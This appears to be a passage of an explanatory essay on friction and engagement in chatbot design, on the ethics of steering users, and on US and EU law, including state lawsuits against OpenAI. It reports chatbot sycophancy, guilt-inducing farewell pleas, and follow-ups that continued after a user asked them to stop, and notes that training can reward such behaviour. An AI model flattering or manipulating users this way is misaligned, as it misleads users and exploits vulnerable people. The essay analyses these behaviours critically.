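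Showing several perspectives, giving hints and asking for a first attempt all take more of the user's time, so they are harder to justify as defaults for everybody. Many of Chen and Gero's participants said they wanted to switch between reflective questions and direct help. One thought Socratic questions were useful for studying but wanted them to be optional for writing. A chatbot could guess which kind of help the user needed, but it would sometimes guess wrong and withhold an answer from someone who had already thought the problem through.

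### When friction stops working

Results from puzzles and meal pictures may not carry over to serious decisions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study by Vejandla and colleagues of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with help from a biased AI. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias in their decisions, particularly among participants with a low "need for cognition", who enjoyed effortful thinking less.

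One possible reason is that extra thought doesn't supply missing information. Someone who thinks longer about a psychiatric case may still find no sign that the recommendation is biased. If the bias matches a stereotype they already hold, they might think of more reasons to agree. The result for need for cognition also suggests that forcing functions may do least for people who are least inclined to check without them.

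Friction may also become less effective with repetition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review computer security research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times, though varying a warning's appearance can slow this decline. People might similarly pay less attention to a question about assumptions if they learned which option to click. Sessions lasted about an hour in the studies by Chen and Gero and by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, and about 15 minutes in the study by Buçinca and colleagues, so these studies can't show how people would treat the same obstacle after a month.

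Even a forcing function that keeps working is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it takes. Suppose that a 30-second wait reduces the share of wrong answers Dana accepts by 16 percentage points, which was the average effect of the three forcing functions in the meal experiment. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and she loses 20 minutes to each error she accepts, the wait saves her an average of 0.1 × 0.16 × 20 = 0.32 minutes per answer, or about 19 seconds, which is less than the time she spends waiting. But if the housing association loses 100 minutes to each one, the wait saves it an average of 1.6 minutes per answer, more than three times the delay. Her employer could therefore reasonably want the wait on even if Dana had good reason to turn it off.

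This calculation also leaves out the correct answers that she might reject. A better design would interrupt her only when an error was likely or would be serious. The simple warnings in AI Watchdog worked roughly this way, appearing only when its software detected manipulation. Such a design depends on good detection, and the software's judgements matched the researchers' script only about 80% of the time during the study. If warnings often appeared for no reason, people would have good grounds to ignore them.

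### Why companies may avoid friction

People may respond to friction in one product by switching to another. If Dana's word processor didn't show her a draft until she had written her own explanation, she could paste the figures into a rival chatbot and have an answer in seconds. The company would lose a customer without getting her to think any harder.

Suppose companies A and B each earn 100 from their chatbots. If only one adds friction, a fifth of its users move to the other. If both add it, users can't switch to an easier chatbot, and a few more people subscribe because the results are better. The table shows invented earnings for each case, with company A's first.

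| | B adds no friction | B adds friction |
|---|---|---|
| A adds no friction | 100, 100 | 120, 80 |
| A adds friction | 80, 120 | 105, 105 |

Both companies would earn more if both added friction than if neither did. But each earns more by leaving it out, whatever the other does, so neither adds it. For a company acting alone, friction increases total earnings only if it raises earnings from each remaining user by more than *l* / (1 − *l*), where *l* is the share of users who leave. If 20% leave, earnings from each remaining user must rise by more than 25%.

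Friction annoys users immediately, while its benefits may take weeks to appear and may be hard to notice at all. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students preferred easy, passive lessons and thought they had learned more from them, although tests showed they had learned more from demanding ones. A company that compared two versions of a chatbot by thumbs-up ratings over a few days would probably reject the more useful one.

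This argument is based on incentives, and there is little direct evidence of how companies make these decisions. Xu and colleagues describe "zero-friction" design as a commercial dogma. Their main evidence is an automated classification of 1,223 research papers, which found that 67.3% of the papers from early 2026 favoured reducing effort. That reflects what academics publish, and companies may have different reasons for what they build.

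Some friction could appeal to a company that wants engagement. Chen and Gero's participants sent an average of 6.04 messages per paragraph to Less is More, which gave one sentence at a time, compared with 2.13 to ChatGPT. A chatbot that replies with questions also gives the user a reason to write back. A company could introduce such designs to raise its message count while saying that they help users think.

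Tools that add friction are easier to sell when the buyer isn't the user. A school that pays for a tutor may prefer hints because it wants students to pass an exam without AI, and the housing association may prefer a compulsory check because it bears most of the consequences of a wrong report. Both could still benefit from the tool even if users found it less pleasant, but they would have to deal with students and employees who kept an unrestricted chatbot open on their phones.

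## The ethics and law of steering users

A tutoring program that gives hints instead of answers steers its users, and so does a companion app that pleads with people not to leave. Most people would object only to the companion app, so their objection can't be to steering itself.

The main ethical argument against designs like the app's plea has four premises:

1. The design predictably changes what people choose.
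2. It does so without their reflective agreement.
3. It serves the company against the users' interests.
4. The company could easily offer an alternative.

The argument's conclusion is that the company should drop the design if all four premises are true. This doesn't rule out road signs, which change what drivers do but which drivers read and agree with. It also doesn't rule out automatic enrolment in a pension when that benefits the employee, as it usually does, even though enrolment relies on inertia. The fourth premise makes an exception for a company that can't remove a harmful feature without ruining the product, though the company may still owe users a warning.

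Someone who judges a design only by its results would not need the second premise, and would accept manipulation that left people better off. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to bypass another person's judgement would not need the third, and might also object to the pension plan.

### Testing the argument on three designs

| | Automatic summary | Follow-up offer | Guilt-inducing farewell |
|---|---|---|---|
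| Changes choices? | Yes, people click on fewer sources | Probably, but there is little public data | Yes, compared with a plain goodbye |
| Without reflective agreement? | Partly, since nobody asked for it | No, if it describes what the user would get | Disputed |
| Against users' interests? | Not shown | Only if they don't need what it offers | Usually, if they want to leave |
| Easy alternative? | A button | A menu of suggestions | An ordinary goodbye |

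The argument is weakest against the automatic summary. In the Google experiment, hiding the summaries made no measurable difference to users' satisfaction and didn't change clicks on ads, so there is little evidence that Google gained at its users' expense. The third premise doesn't cover publishers, who lost visitors, though a newspaper could reasonably argue that it should.

Dana can judge the offer of slides for herself, so the argument mostly doesn't apply to it either. It does apply to a teaser, which withholds what she would need to judge it. An offer is harder to defend once the user has thought about it and refused. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes a private lawsuit which alleges that a woman repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop ending its replies with questions and suggestions, and that it kept returning to them.

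The farewell appeal comes closest to meeting all four premises. Someone who says goodbye generally wants to go, and an ordinary goodbye costs the company nothing. But about three quarters of the people who answered these appeals in the farewell experiment repeated that they were leaving. The appeal had delayed them without changing their minds, so it isn't obvious that it bypassed their judgement.

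### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about cases like this. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making. By this definition, a chatbot's plea may not be manipulation, because users can see what the chatbot is doing, although they may not see a commercial purpose behind it.

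Robert Noggle gave a different account in 1996. On his view, a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator considers wrong for the situation. A guilt trip is a standard example, and it needn't be hidden. If a company tries to make people feel guilty for closing an app, while knowing they have done nothing wrong, it manipulates them even if they recognize the tactic.

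The second premise also depends on what autonomy requires. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described it as the capacity to reflect on one's own desires and to accept or change them. This suggests asking whether users would still accept the influence if they understood how it worked and why the company used it. Many employees would accept automatic enrolment in a pension on those terms, but few people would accept a chatbot that withheld a safety warning to get them to send another message. Similarly, Thaler and Sunstein propose that an organisation should use only nudges it would be willing to defend in public.

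The test has a weakness, because a design can shape people's later opinions of it. Participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred the chatbot that had told them they were right. If a company had asked them whether they liked its replies, they would have said yes, but the test requires informed agreement, and they didn't know how the flattery had affected their judgement.

### When nobody intended the behaviour

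Noggle's account requires someone with an aim, but a chatbot may have learned to plead without anyone intending it. Zinke-Wehlmann, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, reviewed 28 studies and found that dark patterns are commonly defined as *deliberately* steering people, though several studies describe manipulative behaviour that no designer had asked for. Carroll and colleagues, whom the review discusses, explain that training may reward such behaviour, for instance by rewarding engagement, or the model may imitate manipulative text in its training data. When Krauß and colleagues gave language models neutral instructions to build websites, every website included at least one deceptive design. Zinke-Wehlmann carried out the review alone, so nobody else checked how the studies were classified.

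OpenAI's intent is central to the dispute over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* presents sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed for a man who says ChatGPT drew him into delusions, calls what happened to him the "predictable result" of deliberate design choices. OpenAI has described the sycophancy of April 2025 as an unintended effect of several changes to training.

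The Florida complaint also cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" to users about ten times as often as "no". This ratio is weak evidence of intent, or even of sycophancy, because an honest chatbot would also say "yes" far more often than "no" if people mostly ask for things it can do or check facts they already have right.

A company can be at fault for its chatbot's harmful behaviour without having planned it. If the company didn't know about the behaviour and couldn't have known, it has done nothing wrong yet. If it could have found the behaviour with a simple test, it was careless. If it knows and leaves the behaviour in place because the usage figures look good, it has in effect chosen that behaviour. OpenAI looks careless for releasing its April 2025 update without a sycophancy test, but the fact that it withdrew the update within days counts against the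 claim that it wanted the result.

Internal documents could resolve more of these questions than transcripts can. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York's attorney general has demanded records on user engagement and retention from OpenAI as part of a multistate investigation. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

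### Designers, employers and users

Suppose Dana submits the wrong explanation at five o'clock. The chatbot's maker gave it a confident tone, the housing association set the deadline, and Dana decided not to check. Any of them could have prevented the error, and blaming one doesn't clear the others.

Blame should depend more on what each of them knew and could change than on who acted last. The maker can change the design for everybody and has the best data on how often the chatbot is wrong. The association knows what the report is for and can move the deadline or pay for a second reader. Dana has the note about how complaints are counted. Much of the fault is hers if she had a free afternoon and didn't look at it, but more of it belongs to the association if she had only ten minutes and her manager had told her to use AI.

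Responsibility can also be split between companies, and each could blame the other if the law doesn't cover both. One may train a model, another may build a companion app on it, and a user of that app may write the character that begs people to stay. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises Virginia's legislature, recommends that laws cover both chatbot developers and the businesses that deploy the chatbots.

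### The case against compulsory friction

Steering people away from AI can also be wrong. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel them. A user may know that she would learn more by writing a report herself and still prefer to spend the time on something else. A chatbot that requires her to write a draft before it helps overrides that preference for her own good.

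Defenders of convenience also point out that designers can't be neutral, because every interface has some default. But this doesn't justify any particular default. A company can still try to work out which one users would choose if they understood the options, or ask them when they first open the product.

Friction also burdens some people much more than others. Several of the experimental chatbots described earlier would be hard or impossible for some disabled people to use. Someone with the use of one hand may be unable to hold down the four keys that Hold Reveal requires. Timer Lockout's 15-second reading limit is too short for many people who have dyslexia or use a screen reader. Under the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, users should be able to turn off, adjust or extend most time limits on websites. Think Multiplier's 20-word minimum would make people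 who want help writing in a second language write more themselves.

Even a simple delay affects people unequally, because some use chatbots more than others. With a 30-second wait before each answer, someone who asks two questions a day loses a minute, while someone who asks 40, perhaps because they need help reading letters or writing emails, loses 20 minutes. People with two jobs or children to look after also have less time to spare.

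One reply is to let users adjust friction, such as a delay before an answer appears. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished between overriding a person's choice and making sure that the choice is really theirs. A chatbot that asked a user once whether they wanted to try first, and remembered the answer, would make sure the choice was theirs without overriding it. Users should also be able to turn off a delay without having to explain a disability. But the people most likely to accept wrong answers may be the first to turn it off.

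Another reply is to limit friction to high-stakes questions. In the earlier example, the 30-second wait is worthwhile only if an accepted error wastes more than about 31 minutes. That would rule out the wait for most emails and recipes, but not for questions about medicine doses. The chatbot would have to identify which questions are serious, though, and people don't always say why they are asking.

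Mill's principle doesn't protect choices that harm other people. If Dana's mistake leads the association to hire repair crews it doesn't need, tenants pay for it. An employer that requires a check is protecting itself and the tenants, so the requirement isn't paternalistic.

These objections are all weak arguments against removing a chatbot's appeal to stay when a user says goodbye. An ordinary goodbye doesn't slow users down. Some adults may enjoy a possessive character in a role-playing game, but an app can let them ask for one.

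### How legal definitions differ from design research

A design researcher can often identify a dark pattern from a screenshot, but a court usually needs evidence that the practice affected, or was likely to affect, a legally protected decision.

The definition of a dark pattern in California's privacy law sounds broad, but the definition's main effect is that an agreement a business obtains through one doesn't count as consent. A teaser about a haircut doesn't ask for consent, so the rule has little bearing on it.

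American federal law bans unfair and deceptive business practices in general. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A small injury to many people can be substantial. If unwanted follow-up offers took five seconds a week (an invented figure) from each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the total would be about 1.7 million hours a week. But a regulator would struggle to prove the other two conditions, because users can ignore an offer and useful offers save time. The guilt-inducing farewell raises a similar problem, because the user can always close the app. A regulator might do better to argue that children or very lonely people can't reasonably be expected to close it.

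### What eight states allege against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company described its products as safe when they were harmful. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency.

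Arizona alleges in its complaint against OpenAI that ChatGPT was "purposely designed to be overly agreeable and to feign human compassion", as quoted in *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026), a commentary hostile to the company. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said OpenAI wanted to keep young users "engaged for as long as possible" and capture their data. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the allegation that agreeable, apparently compassionate replies encouraged people to trust the chatbot and spend more time with it.

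These are several claims, and the evidence for them varies.

| Allegation | Evidence from outside the complaints |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT was overly agreeable | OpenAI admitted this of its April 2025 update |
| OpenAI designed it that way to increase engagement | OpenAI used approval ratings and usage data, but says the sycophancy was unintended |
| Agreeable replies make people use a chatbot more | Participants in experiments said they would return, but nobody recorded whether they did |
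| ChatGPT harms critical thinking | Short experiments found lower scores after people lost access to AI, but there is little evidence about lasting effects |

Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so the complaints are not independent investigations. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that all the states but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

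OpenAI responded that it has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that "no system can be perfect". It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average reveals little about the heaviest users, except that at most one in twelve teenagers can be spending three hours a day on ChatGPT, which could still be a large number.

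The states want penalties, refunds for consumers, the surrender of profits and changes to ChatGPT. No court appears to have ruled on the engagement claims yet, and Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* rightly stresses that they are allegations.

### Related lawsuits and OpenAI's defence

In January 2026, Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot, against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Kentucky alleges that the chatbot's addictive design hooks minors, according to JCOTS's summary of the complaint. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Florida argues that the company built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to maximise engagement and subscription revenue, according to Shanley's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*.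 In September, the state asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

Texas followed on October 23 with a suit alleging that the chatbot is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton was then running for the US Senate with financial backing from Elon Musk, a competitor of OpenAI, according to Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*. These circumstances are a reason to read the complaint carefully, but they don't show that its allegations are false.

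In a motion in other cases, which concern a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). This matters because American law has special rules that make manufacturers liable for defective products. The argument would help OpenAI less against the eight states, which rely mainly on consumer protection laws that generally cover services too.

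In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled in a lawsuit that a mother had brought against Character.AI after her son's suicide. The judge let claims about the app's design go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

### American chatbot laws

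State legislatures have moved faster than the courts. JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and 16 states with new laws by the end of July. Most of these laws deal with suicide, sexual content and chatbots that pose as doctors, but some provisions concern engagement.

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, is the model for much of the other state legislation. It requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Bills in other states commonly add limits on unpredictable rewards and manipulative design for minors. New York's earlier law requires companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect users at risk of suicide, but that requirement does little to limit the length of conversations.

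A reminder after three hours affects only very long sessions. If OpenAI's figure for teenagers is right, most teenagers would never see one. That may be appropriate for a law aimed at extreme cases, but it does not address follow-up offers or sycophancy.

The category of companion chatbots is also too narrow to cover the problem. JCOTS cites a British survey in which 79% of teenagers had used an AI companion, and the one they preferred was ChatGPT. JCOTS warns that the long lists of exemptions in these laws could exclude mainstream chatbots. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after changes requested by industry representatives, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. Many of the bills also exempt tools for internal business use, so they would not protect Dana at work.

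JCOTS recommends that Virginia go further. Its options include an exit without friction for all users, a default model with limited sycophancy, and follow-up questions that are off until the user turns them on. These would change the default while leaving adults free to choose otherwise. The report also proposes a break reminder every two hours for everyone, which is a mild form of compulsory friction.

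Such rules may face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, or whether users have a right to receive it. A rule about what a chatbot may say when someone leaves restricts words, so it would probably be harder to defend than a rule about the size of an exit button.

### What EU law covers and leaves out

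The European Union has no law specifically about engagement features in chatbots. Three general laws cover parts of the subject.

| Law | What it prohibits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms whose interfaces deceive or manipulate users | Services that don't spread users' content to the public, and practices that consumer or data protection law already covers |
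| AI Act | Manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Manipulation that only wastes time or causes minor harm |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading or aggressive practices that affect consumers' decisions | People using a product for work |

The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces on *online platforms*, such as social networks, which store users' content and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't easily fit that definition, though a chatbot inside a social network might fall under the ban as part of the network's interface.

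The AI Act's ban has applied since February 2025. It covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, and under the Act's preamble a company need not have intended the harm. The ban can therefore cover behaviour that emerges from training. However, the harm must be significant, which is a high threshold. A plea that keeps an adult talking for an extra minute wouldn't meet it, but one that kept a suicidal teenager from seeking help might.

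The consumer directive has no such threshold. According to the European Commission's guidance, the decisions the directive protects include continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. On that reading, a guilt-inducing farewell could be an aggressive practice. The guidance doesn't bind courts, however. The directive also protects only people acting outside their work, so Dana has no claim under it when a chatbot delays her at the office.

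The problem of users accepting wrong answers gets even less attention. Under the AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, should be able to stay aware of automation bias. A chatbot that drafts a report on complaints isn't normally classed as high-risk.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps. The Commission has consulted the public on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of that year. Companies have no obligations under it yet, because the European Parliament and the member states must first agree on a text, which often takes years.

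### A duty of care and its critics

Some advocates would replace lists of banned features with a general duty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to make chatbot companies take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary promises and have strong incentives to increase engagement. It cites leaked documents that showed Meta training chatbots to message users first, to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

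Unlike a ban on streaks, a general duty could cover manipulative features that nobody has thought of yet. But it would leave companies less certain whether they comply. A company can easily tell whether it sends a reminder every three hours, but it can't be sure a jury will consider its follow-up offers reasonable. It might respond by removing useful features or excluding minors altogether. It may also have to collect more personal data to determine who is a minor, a risk that JCOTS raises about several state bills.

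The White House also argued against state regulation in a December 2025 executive order, saying that a patchwork of state rules makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The order made an exception for child safety, which JCOTS says helps explain why several states concentrated on minors. OpenAI, which faces eight lawsuits, has called for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Such policies would serve its interests, but its point about competition is fair, since users can leave a restricted chatbot for an unrestricted one. Americans for Responsible Innovation itself warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards.

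In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's complaint to guide other plaintiffs and lawmakers whether or not the state wins. Lawmakers might then base rules on allegations that no court has tested. JCOTS accepts that there is little evidence of a general causal link between particular design features and emotional harm, but still recommends legislation. It argues that governments waited too long for conclusive evidence about social media, and that companies hold much of the data researchers would need.

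The two sides differ mainly over which mistake would be worse. A needless break reminder delays adults by a few seconds, so a legislature can reasonably require one on weak evidence and repeal it later. A ban on minors using chatbots would take away a tool that many of them use for schoolwork, so it needs much stronger evidence. JCOTS proposes that companies report harmful incidents and complaints, and that the commission review the data after a year. Lawmakers could use those reports to tighten rules that were too weak or drop ones that had no effect.
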